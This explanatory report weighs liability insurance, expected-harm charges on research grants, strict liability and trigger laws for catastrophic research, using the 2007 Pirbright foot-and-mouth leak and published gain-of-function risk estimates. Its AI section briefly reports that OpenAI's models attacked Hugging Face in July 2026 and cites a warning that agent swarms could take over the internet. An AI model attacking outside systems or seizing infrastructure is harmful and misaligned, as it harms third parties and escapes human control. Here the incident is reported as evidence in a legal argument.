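# Liability insurance and trigger laws for research that could cause catastrophes

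## Research that can harm outsiders, and the law's ways of charging for it

Liability insurance for dangerous research is a proposed way to make laboratories and their funders pay in advance for the risks their work imposes on other people. Trigger laws, a related proposal, are statutes that a legislature passes now but that impose duties only when a stated event occurs. Both proposals concern research with a small chance of enormous harm, such as experiments on viruses that could start a pandemic or the development of the most capable AI systems. The problem is older than either technology, and a much smaller accident at an English animal-disease site in 2007 involved many of the same difficulties.

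### The outbreak at Pirbright

On 3 August 2007, tests confirmed foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, pigs and sheep, at a farm in Surrey. The only two organisations licensed to work with the live virus in the UK shared a site a few kilometres away, at Pirbright. They were the Institute for Animal Health (IAH), a publicly funded research laboratory, and Merial, a vaccine manufacturer. Spratt (2007), who led the *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* for the government, reported that both had been using the outbreak strain that July. Scientists did not believe the strain still circulated in nature.

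IAH used small amounts of the virus in laboratory experiments. Merial grew two batches of 6,000 litres each, treated the waste with citric acid, and sent it through an underground pipe to a plant where IAH added caustic soda to kill any remaining virus. Nobody had checked how well the acid worked on the semi-solid residue from vaccine production. Spratt estimated that even if the acid destroyed 99.99% of the virus, about a billion infectious units would have entered the pipe. The pipe had misaligned joints and roots growing into it. Heavy rain fell around 20 July, while builders' lorries were crossing the ground above. The most likely explanation is that virus leaked into the soil and left the site on the lorries' wheels.

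Spratt had no experimental proof of this route. He also could not tell whose virus it was, because the outbreak strain differed from Merial's stock at five positions in its genetic sequence and from IAH's at six.

The disease reached eight premises, and officials had 2,160 animals slaughtered. Anderson (2008), who reviewed the government's response in *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*, puts the cost at £47 million for the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) and £100 million for the livestock industry. Farmers who never had a sick animal bore much of the industry's loss, because the government stopped livestock movements across Great Britain and the EU banned exports. FarmingUK's *CLA says Pirbright decision disrespects rural economy* attributes the industry's loss to missed sales, movement restrictions and extra feed. The losses could have been far larger, since an outbreak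 in 2001, which began with infected imports, cost the public sector over £3 billion and the private sector over £5 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 outbreak of foot and mouth disease*.

Surrey County Council considered prosecuting the two organisations for breaching their licences but decided against it. The two shared the drains, so the council could not prove which was responsible, according to Farmers Weekly's *No prosecutions over foot-and-mouth outbreak*. Even a conviction would have brought a fine of at most £5,000.

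Fourteen farmers sued for damages in the civil courts. Seven had lost animals to the cull, and IAH and Merial paid them everything they claimed without admitting liability, as the judge, Tugendhat (2009), recorded in *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors*. The other seven had healthy animals that they could not move or sell, and they recovered nothing. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) write in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* that prosecutors could not seek damages because nobody could show negligence by a specific party. That fits the abandoned prosecution, but damages were a matter for the civil courts.

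The farmers lost even though the court assumed, for the purposes of the hearing, that IAH, Merial or both had been negligent. *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009), a summary by Old Square Chambers, the barristers' chambers that represented IAH, explains the reasoning. English law generally does not award damages for purely financial loss that results from harm to someone else's property. Some of the losses might have counted as physical, since an animal that waits too long for slaughter can grow too fat, but Tugendhat held that these were too indirect. If the farmers could sue over a movement ban, so could hauliers, slaughterhouses and auctioneers. A court had rejected a claim by cattle auctioneers on similar grounds in 1966, in *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute*.

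The seven farmers had also relied on *Rylands v Fletcher*, an old English rule about dangerous things that escape from a person's land, and the same limit applied there. So a law that only removed the need to prove carelessness would have left most of the £100 million in losses with the people who suffered them, because it would not have changed which losses could be recovered.

### Why an unpaid risk grows

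An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. As a result, prices do not fully capture costs (Helbling 2010, *What Are Externalities?*). A farmer in Wales who could not sell his sheep in September 2007 bore part of the cost of research and vaccine production in Surrey, and neither the research budgets nor the price of the vaccine included his loss.

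With accidents, the cost is uncertain until one happens. Economists therefore work with expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, usually stated in money per year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year brought a one in 50 chance of a leak as costly as the one in 2007 and a one in 1,000 chance of an outbreak on the scale of 2001:

- £147 million × 1/50 = about £2.9 million a year
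- £8 billion × 1/1,000 = £8 million a year

The total is about £11 million a year, and nearly three quarters of it comes from a disaster that the site has never caused.

If new pipes cost £500,000 a year over their lifetime and halved both probabilities, they would save the laboratory and other people a total of about £5.5 million a year, so they would be worth buying. But a laboratory that expects to pay for only 5% of the harm would save about £270,000 a year by installing them, which is less than they cost, so it would be better off financially keeping the old pipes. The threat of a £5,000 fine hardly changes this, since a one in 50 chance of paying it adds £100 a year to the laboratory's expected costs. Farquhar and colleagues make the general argument, from economic theory, that when the people who decide on a risk do not bear it, they take more of it than is good for society as a whole.

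Spratt found letters about replacing the drains going back to 2003. Arguments over cost and over Merial's share of the responsibility had slowed progress. Hilary Benn, the minister in charge of Defra, told MPs that nobody had looked down the drains. His evidence, in the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Minutes of Evidence* (2007), also makes it hard to blame a simple shortage of money, because £31 million had gone into the site and the discussions about how to spend it had not covered the drains. *Requiring liability insurance for dual-use research with potentially catastrophic consequences*, a set of notes from the policy group Global Priorities Project, suggests that a laboratory that knew it was liable for some of the costs to outsiders might have taken more precautions. That seems plausible, though it can't be tested.

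Defra licensed the site, was IAH's largest customer, and lost £47 million, so it bore much of the risk itself. Yet its inspector knew that live virus was probably reaching the drains. According to Anderson, he trusted the final treatment plant to deal with it, and the department's senior managers never heard about the weaknesses. Bearing a cost does not seem to be enough if the people who could prevent it never see a figure for it. This is perhaps the best reason to prefer an annual bill to one that arrives after a disaster.

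### Charging after the harm, and before it

Damages are the familiar way to charge for harm after it happens. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. Either rule can influence a laboratory years before any accident, but only to the extent that the laboratory expects to have to pay. It will expect this less if victims cannot identify who harmed them, if the law does not recognise their losses, or if the laboratory could not afford the award.

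The law can also charge for risk before any harm occurs. A legislature can require laboratories to buy insurance, so that they pay premiums even in years when nothing goes wrong. It can also have an official body estimate the expected harm and collect that amount for the state. Farquhar and colleagues, who want research grants to reflect the cost of risk, consider such a charge particularly useful where someone might misuse published results. An official can set the charge without having to trace a terrorist attack to a scientific paper, which a victim would struggle to do.

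Under licensing, an official decides who may do the work and on what conditions, and can punish a breach even if it hurts nobody. Licensing puts no price on the risk, so safety depends heavily on how closely the official oversees the work. The Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Sixth Report* says that before the outbreak, less than half of one veterinary official's time covered every laboratory handling the most dangerous class of animal pathogens, and the local officers responsible for enforcement had never used their powers.

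Licensing worked better once people were paying attention. The government insisted on improvements to the drains before it let Merial restart. In November 2007 a faulty valve again released virus into the drains, but this time they contained it. The Health and Safety Executive, which had taken over enforcement, later prosecuted IAH's successor, The Pirbright Institute, for licence breaches that released no virus, and the institute accepted a fine of £22,000.

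A trigger law can use any of these tools, but the duty to insure, pay or stop work takes effect only when an event stated in the law occurs.

Charging for a risk before an accident requires an insurer or the state to estimate the accident's probability. A court that charges afterward can measure the actual harm instead, but it needs a claimant and a defendant able to pay. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), a standard economic analysis, compares liability with safety regulation on four grounds: who knows more about the danger, whether the injurer could pay, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

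The Pirbright case is mixed on these grounds. Merial knew best what it was putting into the pipe, which favours liability, because a company that expects to pay has a reason to use what it knows. But the shared drains protected both organisations from prosecution, and the rule on financial loss protected them from most of the civil claims. Those facts favour regulation, or at least a charge that does not depend on a lawsuit.

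### How a liability policy works

Under a liability policy, an insurer promises to pay damages that the policyholder comes to owe to other people. The policyholder pays a premium for this, usually yearly. The policyholder also pays the first part of any loss, called the deductible (or the excess in Britain), and the insurer pays the rest, up to a maximum called the limit. Reinsurance is insurance that the insurer buys from a reinsurer against its own largest losses.

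If a laboratory whose policy had a £1 million deductible and a £100 million limit had been legally liable for the whole £147 million for the 2007 outbreak, it would have paid the first £1 million and its insurer the next £100 million. If the insurer had bought reinsurance for everything above £20 million, the reinsurer would have covered £80 million of the insurer's share. The laboratory would have owed the remaining £46 million from its own funds, and victims would have gone uncompensated for any part it could not pay.

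The insurer would need £2 million a year to break even on a payment of £100 million once in 50 years. It would charge more, because it has staff to pay and the leak might come in the first year, before it has collected much.

A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. Under the law as Tugendhat applied it, the policy would have paid for the culled herds but nothing to the farmers caught by the movement ban, and the premium would have been correspondingly low. A law firm's note on Mondaq (2009) called his ruling reassuring for liability insurers. Compulsory insurance can turn a legal liability into a yearly premium, but that premium won't reflect harms for which nobody is liable.

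### Catastrophic risk

Motor insurers set premiums from an enormous number of past claims, but serious escapes from laboratories are rare, so insurers have few cases to work from. In Britain, the best-known case before Pirbright was in 1978, when smallpox virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham and led to the country's last fatal case of the disease, as the Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee recalls. A laboratory with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster each year has about a 74% chance of getting through 30 years without one. At 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 97%. An insurer therefore can't learn much about which kind of laboratory it is covering from 30 years without a disaster, even though the safer one should pay a tenth of the premium.

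Costs are also hard to predict, even for a disease as well studied as this one. A model that Defra commissioned in 2005 estimated that the average small outbreak would involve six infected premises and cost £20 million. Two years later, an outbreak on eight premises cost £147 million, though the two figures may not cover the same expenses.

The possible losses are also larger than anyone could pay. In 2012 research groups reported altering H5N1 bird flu, which is often fatal in people, so that it could spread through the air between mammals. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research, which in this report means experiments expected to make a dangerous pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Farquhar and colleagues note that a global pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people and that covering it would bankrupt even the largest reinsurers. Any real policy would have a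 limit far below the losses from such a pandemic.

The victims of a pandemic would live in nearly every country, under different liability laws, and most would have had no say in the rules the laboratory worked under. The farmers affected in 2007 at least shared a court system and a government with the laboratories.

Still, some disasters of this kind are at least partly insurable. An accident that did £10 billion of damage would ruin most laboratories and exhaust their cover, but claimants could sue and insurers could pay up to their limits. A catastrophe that killed nearly everyone, or that ended orderly government, would leave nobody to bring a claim and no court to hear it. An insurer with a £1 billion limit would pay £1 billion after the first event and nothing after the second. Its premium therefore doesn't reflect the risk of the worst outcome, however likely, and neither does the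 threat of damages. A state charge could reflect that risk, because officials can put a value on a harm before it happens, and a licensing body can refuse to allow the work at all. Courts could address the risk only indirectly and before a catastrophe, by awarding damages for near misses, which are accidents that did little harm but showed that a catastrophe was possible.

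## Adding expected harm to the cost of a research grant

Grant reviewers compare a project's scientific promise with its cost, but that cost covers salaries, equipment and buildings and leaves out the chance of harming outsiders. *Requiring liability insurance for dual-use research with potentially catastrophic consequences* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) proposed that the law make laboratories insure themselves before they do such work. In *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) proposed adding an independent estimate of the expected damage to the budget of each project that could cause a catastrophe. Scientists would continue to judge the benefits. The 2017 article by Farquhar and colleagues is a fuller version of the same proposal. In the 2016 and 2017 papers, insurance is one way to set the amount, and the alternative is a risk assessment commissioned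 by the state, followed by a charge.

Assessors would convert expected deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use figures of about that size.

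Suppose two teams each ask for $1 million a year to study how flu adapts to mammals. One would work with a live virus that has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills 5 million people. That is half an expected death a year, or $5 million if each life is valued at $10 million, so the project's full cost is $6 million. The other team would use a virus that cannot spread, so its full cost stays at $1 million. A panel could still choose the riskier project, but only if its members thought the results were worth six times as much. The riskier team would also have a reason to make its work safer, since $200,000 of equipment that halved the chance of a pandemic would reduce the expected harm by $2.5 million.

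Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the present arrangement as a hidden subsidy, which lets a dangerous project win funding over a safer one that is almost as good.

### Why the proposal leaves the benefits unpriced

After the H5N1 experiments of 2012, scientists argued for years over whether such work was worth the danger. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, then hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits.

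*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) summarises the methods of the eight-month study that Casagrande led. The team estimated the risk of accidents in numbers and the risk of theft or misuse partly in numbers. According to Farquhar and colleagues, it described the benefits only in words, so nobody could subtract one from the other. The study also focused on how much riskier the modified viruses were than natural ones, but pricing a grant requires the total risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that Gryphon did not fully endorse the total figures it gave.

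Accidents are easier to put numbers on than discoveries because analysts know roughly what would have to happen. A worker must become infected, the infection must leave the building, and early attempts to control it must fail. Accident records and disease models give an uncertain probability for each step. Nobody can draw up a similar list of what an experiment might discover. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the scientists who reconstructed the 1918 flu virus. Critics called the promised benefits vague, but the scientists later said the work had helped in managing the 2009 flu pandemic.

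In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) support the funding pause and argue that reviewers should compare an experiment's benefits with what the same money would achieve elsewhere in flu research. The hope of an unforeseen discovery is no reason to prefer the dangerous experiment, because a safer experiment might also produce one. A panel could make this comparison and also add the expected harm to the grant's cost.

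### Insurance or an official charge

An insurer that sets its premium too low loses its own money. Farquhar and colleagues add that experienced insurers allow for the "winner's curse", in which the company that offers the cheapest quote, and so wins the customer, is often the one that has most underestimated the risk. An official who sets a charge too low loses nothing personally, and may come under pressure from universities or from opponents of the research. A laboratory also could not shop around for a lower official charge, as it could for insurance. One argument in the discussion of the 2014 notes is that a safe laboratory should be able to find cheap cover even if politicians exaggerate its dangers.

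The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. took up the insurance proposal in *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, when the Biden administration was consulting on new research rules. He hoped that insurers would take risk assessment away from people with a stake in the result. But he conceded that most of those who know enough to assess the risk belong to the community that would have to buy the insurance, so the same dispute might continue under an insurance system. An insurer may want an accurate assessment more than an official does, but it would have to consult the same few experts.

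Deliberate misuse could account for much of the expected harm, and an official charge can cover it even if nobody identifies a culprit. Gryphon concluded that the risks from misuse looked at least as large as those from accidents, so a premium that covered only accidents might miss half the expected harm or more. Under the proposal in the 2014 notes, laboratories would be liable only for simple, direct consequences, such as the accidental or deliberate release of a virus they had made. That would include an attack with a stolen virus, but not one that followed a published method. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that courts might use "market share" liability, which divides the damages among several possible sources when a victim cannot show which one was responsible.

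An insurance premium would also be much smaller than the expected harm, because any policy limits how much the insurer pays. If a laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic and $1 billion of cover, its expected claims are $100,000 a year, whether the pandemic would kill one million people or 100 million.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2016) leave open who would make the official assessments and whether the money should stay in one country when the risk is global. They suggest that the natural recipients are the health and disaster agencies that would have to deal with a pandemic. They do not feel able to choose between the two approaches.

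### What the published estimates come to in dollars

A calculation in Lipsitch and Inglesby's paper can serve as a trial price. From 2004 to 2010, US laboratories working with the most tightly regulated pathogens reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or roughly 0.2% per laboratory per year. Modeled estimates of the chance that one infected worker sets off global spread range from 5% to 60%, so each laboratory would have a 0.01% to 0.12% chance of starting a pandemic each year. Flu pandemics have infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. If a new pandemic infected the same share of the roughly 7 billion people alive when the paper was written, and killed 1% to 60% of those infected, 17 million to 1.6 billion people would die.

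The paper gives a death toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion, which does not follow from its own inputs. Its best-known result, 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year, is closer to what the inputs give, which is about 1,700 to 1.9 million. At $10 million a life, the expected harm from running one laboratory for one year is $20 billion to $14 trillion using the published range, or $17 billion to $19 trillion using the recalculated one. No laboratory could pay even the lowest figure, though the highest assumes the worst case for every input.

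Lipsitch and Inglesby offered the calculation as an illustration and listed reasons why it might be too high or too low. Many of the laboratories have better protection than level 3 requires, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the infection rate look too low. Records from one NIH institute show three infections in 634,500 hours of work, which suggests a rate of about 1% a year for each full-time worker, and so a higher price.

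Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam studies how flu spreads between ferrets, reached a very different answer in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He noted that none of the reported infections involved a virus and inferred a risk below 1 in 70,000 per worker per year. He then assumed that sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs cut the risk by a factor of ten, and reduced it further for vaccination and antiviral drugs. With ten workers, he expected less than one infection in a million years. He also divided the chance of onward spread by 100 because treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine them, and by two because the viruses spread less easily than pandemic flu. By his estimate, an infection that spread to others would occur less than once in 33 billion years.

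Fouchier thought Lipsitch and Inglesby's death toll was unrealistic but did not offer his own. Combining their death toll with his probabilities gives a price between about $420 and $480,000 a year. His estimate of the chance of a pandemic differs from theirs by a factor of about 40 million.

In their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that Fouchier had no data to support the factor of ten for safer working or the factor of 100 for quarantine. They thought drugs and a vaccine together might make a worker five to eight times less infectious, but only if someone noticed the infection in time. Seeing no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15% a year, not much below their own figure of 0.2%.

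They also described three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff moved dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories, thinking it was harmless or not knowing it was contaminated. This seems the most damaging objection to Fouchier's figure, because the chance of an escape can't be lower than the chance of an accident that bypasses all of a laboratory's protections, however many there are.

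In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz (2015) accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument but used an ordinary 10% chance of global spread and 140 million deaths. That gives 14 expected deaths per laboratory-year, valued at $140 million. In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, Fouchier (2015) complained that Klotz had offered no scientific justification for the challenge.

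| Estimate | Yearly chance of a pandemic, per laboratory | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year | Price at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, recalculated | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 830 | 17 million to 1.6 billion | 1,700 to 1.9 million | $17 billion to $19 trillion |
| Klotz, with Fouchier's infection rate | 1 in 10 million | 140 million | 14 | $140 million |
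| Fouchier, with Lipsitch and Inglesby's toll | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | 17 million to 1.6 billion | 0.00004 to 0.05 | $420 to $480,000 |

Gryphon's figures also give a high price. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this kind of US research at 0.002% to 0.1%, and the deaths from a laboratory outbreak of unmodified flu at 4 million to 80 million. At $10 million per death, the expected harm is between $800 million and $800 billion a year for the whole country.

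Averaging the estimates does little to settle the price. A funder who was 99% confident in Fouchier and gave only a 1% chance to Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure would still arrive at $170 million a year. Almost all of that comes from the 1%, so the price depends mostly on how much weight the funder gives to the pessimistic estimate, which would make it hard to defend charging a laboratory that amount.

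The calculation is more useful in reverse, to find how small the risk must be for a project to be worth funding. Suppose reviewers think a project's results are worth $1 million a year more than its ordinary costs. If a pandemic would kill 140 million people, the project is worth funding only if its yearly chance of starting one is below about 1 in 1.4 billion. Reviewers who can't agree on the true probability might still agree that nobody has shown it to be that small.

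Farquhar and colleagues defend explicit estimates because such estimates let people see where they disagree. The exchange over Fouchier's figure supports this, since the critics could name the factors they rejected. Better evidence on those factors would help, and Ritterson and Casagrande of Gryphon called for more research on laboratory accidents in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017).

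### Objections to charging laboratories

Governments fund research because it benefits many people who never pay for it. The 2014 notes give this as the reason it is fair to charge a laboratory for the harm without crediting it for these benefits, and add that leaving out the harm favours unsafe research over safe research. This argument is convincing for work on public grants, but weaker for a company that pays for its own experiments and captures only part of their value.

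Laboratories would also have less to spend on science if the charge came out of existing budgets. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose that the government increase life-science funding to compensate. Much of the money would go from the treasury to the laboratories and back to public agencies, but dangerous projects would still become more expensive than safe ones. The extra money has to go to the field as a whole, because if the funder refunded each project's charge, nobody would have a reason to choose the safer experiment. A government could easily cover a charge of $480,000 per laboratory, but it would not pay $17 billion.

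Laboratories may hide accidents if reporting them raises their costs. Lipsitch and Inglesby say that laboratory infections are already usually underreported internationally. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that official assessors could ignore recent accidents, or that the law could forbid insurers to raise premiums after one. Either rule would protect reporting, but the price would then no longer reflect some of the best evidence of a laboratory's safety. Insurers could still give discounts for things they can inspect, such as equipment and training.

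Farquhar and colleagues would limit the paperwork by starting with the research covered by the 2014 pause, or by setting one price for each broad category of work. One drawback of a category price is that a laboratory that improves its own safety pays the same as before.

Research could also move to countries that do not charge for expected harm. Farquhar and colleagues expect that many researchers would rather stay at leading laboratories, and suggest that top journals could require proof of insurance before publishing some kinds of paper. The same article cites a 2012 survey of 127 life-science journals, none of which reported ever rejecting a paper on biosecurity grounds. But an editor could check an insurance certificate more easily than the danger of an experiment. Pielke notes that military and secret research would escape any such scheme.

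Countries would also need to agree on what counts as safe. NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported that company representatives at a meeting in London in June 2018 were worried about the lack of international standards for assessing such experiments. NTI thought insurers were unlikely to set safety conditions for cover without a widely agreed approach. It planned a working group on the problem for 2019.

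### US policy since 2025

The main US measures since 2025 restrict or review dangerous research without putting a price on its risk. In May 2025 President Trump ordered NIH and other funders to pause or review projects that might involve "dangerous gain-of-function research", and asked for a new policy, which the White House published in the summer of 2026. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), the policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including those that could make a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading the immune system, and those that revive extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu virus. An independent board, rather than the funding agencies, reviews any project that might fall under the rules. Researchers who break the rules lose their federal money and cannot receive new federal life-science grants for five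 years. Because these penalties apply only to breaches, a laboratory that complies pays nothing for whatever risk remains.

The policy also requires applicants to assess the risks and benefits of their own projects before they request funding. Gryphon could not complete this comparison quantitatively, and applicants have an interest in the result because they want the grant.

Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control, said the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. Infectious-disease experts have warned that limits on carefully regulated research could weaken preparations for future outbreaks (Martonicz 2026, *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*).

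For experiments that make flu more transmissible, a ban and a charge for expected harm might have the same effect, since no grant could cover a charge of $17 billion or even $140 million. The two policies would differ more for less dangerous work. About half of the 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Huxiu reports that the pause continues. A charge based on expected harm would probably be modest for many of these projects, and they could go ahead if reviewers thought them worth the full cost.

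Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act also relies on approval. As introduced, the bill would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board that could block federal funding for high-risk research. NIH has separately proposed replacing its safety guidelines for genetic research with rules that cover all biological hazards. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a larger role for each institution's safety committees and less paperwork for low-risk research.

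The White House policy works through federal grants, so it does not cover research funded by companies or private donors. The administration says it wants a law to cover that research, but Congress would have to pass it. A charge included only in federal grants would also miss privately funded research, while a law that made every laboratory liable for the harm it caused and required it to carry insurance could cover it.

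## Strict liability for dangerous research

To win a negligence claim against a laboratory, an injured person usually has to identify a precaution that the laboratory should have taken. Under strict liability, they only have to show that the laboratory's work caused a kind of harm that the law recognises. In a full negligence trial over the Pirbright outbreak, the lawyers would have argued over whether a careful operator would have replaced the drains. Strict liability would have removed that argument, but the claimants would still have had to prove causation and a recognised kind of harm.

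### How negligence allows too much risky work

A well-run negligence system gives laboratories a reason to take every sensible precaution, since they can then avoid paying damages. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) why this is not enough. Careful work still carries some risk, and a laboratory that takes reasonable care does not pay for it. The laboratory therefore does more of the work than it would if it had to pay.

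Suppose a laboratory can run up to four experiments a year with a dangerous virus. Without special precautions, each experiment has an expected harm to outsiders of £100,000. Sealed cabinets cost £20,000 per experiment and reduce the expected harm to £40,000. Some of the experiments are worth more than others, after ordinary costs:

| Experiment | Value to the laboratory | Cost of cabinets | Expected harm with cabinets | Net gain to society |
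|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £200,000 | £20,000 | £40,000 | £140,000 |
| B | £120,000 | £20,000 | £40,000 | £60,000 |
| C | £50,000 | £20,000 | £40,000 | −£10,000 |
| D | £30,000 | £20,000 | £40,000 | −£30,000 |

With no liability, the laboratory runs all four experiments without cabinets, and society gains nothing because the expected harm and the value are both £400,000. Under negligence, the laboratory buys the cabinets, because a court would expect it to spend £20,000 per experiment to prevent £60,000 of harm. It then owes nothing for the remaining harm because it has taken reasonable care. It still runs all four experiments, since even D is worth more than the cabinets cost, and society gains a net £160,000.

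Under strict liability, the laboratory buys the cabinets because they reduce the damages it expects to pay. But each experiment now costs the laboratory £60,000, so it drops C and D, and society gains £200,000.

A court could in theory reach the same result under negligence by asking whether anyone should have run experiment C, but courts rarely ask this kind of question. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Judges would find that question even harder to answer about an experiment.

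The example assumes that the laboratory can pay, that it receives the whole value of its work, and that victims can do nothing to protect themselves. The last assumption is reasonable for a new pandemic but less so for a cyberattack, because a company that expects full compensation has less reason to secure its own computers.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts already apply strict liability to some unusually risky activities. The English rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir and the water broke through old shafts into a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had to pay even though he had not been careless, because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. Later judges limited the rule to extraordinary uses of land and foreseeable types of damage, and excluded claims for personal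 injury. A farmer could therefore use the rule to claim for cattle infected by a virus that escaped from a laboratory, but it would not cover people who fell ill.

American courts developed a broader rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, and it does cover personal injury. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises the case law in its Restatements, which many courts follow. The second Restatement of Torts (1977) lists six factors:

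- a high degree of risk of some harm
- a likelihood that the harm will be great
- an inability to eliminate the risk through reasonable care
- how uncommon the activity is
- how unsuitable the location is
- whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community

The third Restatement (2010) reduces these to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. A judge, not a jury, decides whether an activity meets these requirements, as Weil explains in Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

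A laboratory that makes flu viruses more transmissible could clearly cause great harm, but the probability in any one year is low. The low probability need not defeat a strict liability claim, because the commentary to the second Restatement accepts a slight probability if the possible harm is large enough, and gives a nuclear explosion as an example.

The argument would mostly be about whether care can eliminate the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. A US appeals court refused to apply strict liability to the company that shipped it, because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak. A laboratory could argue that careful maintenance would also have prevented the leak from Pirbright's drains. But the mistakes at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suggest that reasonable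 care makes such errors rarer without eliminating them. A judge who believed Fouchier's estimate of the risk would have to reject the claim.

Few laboratories do this work, so it is not in common use. Location helps the claimant a little if the laboratory is in a large city, as Fouchier's is, though a pandemic could start almost anywhere. Value to the community is harder to assess, because the judge would have to weigh benefits that even Gryphon did not quantify. Under the third Restatement, value to the community is no longer a factor.

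**Training a frontier AI model.** A claimant could easily find statements from developers about how much harm their systems could do. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the whole internet, and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars or more without safeguards. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) reports both the attack and the warning.

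The factor about care also favours the claimant, perhaps more clearly for AI than for pathogens. Biologists know how to contain a virus, even if they sometimes fail, whereas nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable AI system reliably safe.

Whether frontier AI is in common use is less clear. Only a few companies train frontier models, but a large part of the population uses them. The third Restatement's commentary treats supplying electricity and gas as common because nearly every home is connected, even though few companies do it. An AI company could argue that its service is similar. The claimant would reply that the dangerous activity is training a new and more capable model, which hardly anyone does. Under the older test, location would barely matter for software, but value to the community would count heavily in the developer's favor.

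Even a claimant who won on all of these points might recover little, because the doctrine covers physical harm. A cyberattack that stopped banks from making payments would cause mostly financial losses, like those of the farmers who could not sell healthy animals in 2007.

A legislature could settle the question by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model are abnormally dangerous. Developers whose training runs exceed 10²⁶ computing operations would be strictly liable for events that killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage within a year. They could not claim as a defense that the model had acted unexpectedly. Businesses that only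 use the models would be exempt, as would universities.

These thresholds seem oddly placed. Ordinary law would still govern an accident that killed 50 people, even though a large developer could easily pay the damages. A disaster on the scale Amodei describes might cost more than the developer owns.

### The argument for strict liability in AI

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has made the most detailed case for using strict liability to govern AI. In 2024 Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in the online magazine *Lawfare* that tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that tort law should be the main way to govern AI.

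Weil starts from an externality: developers who train and release a powerful model impose risks on people who are neither their customers nor their investors. Economists usually recommend taxing pollution, because the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide is fairly well known but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. Weil thinks the opposite is true of AI, because officials cannot tell in advance how much risk a given model adds, but investigators will often be able to tell after an accident which system caused it.

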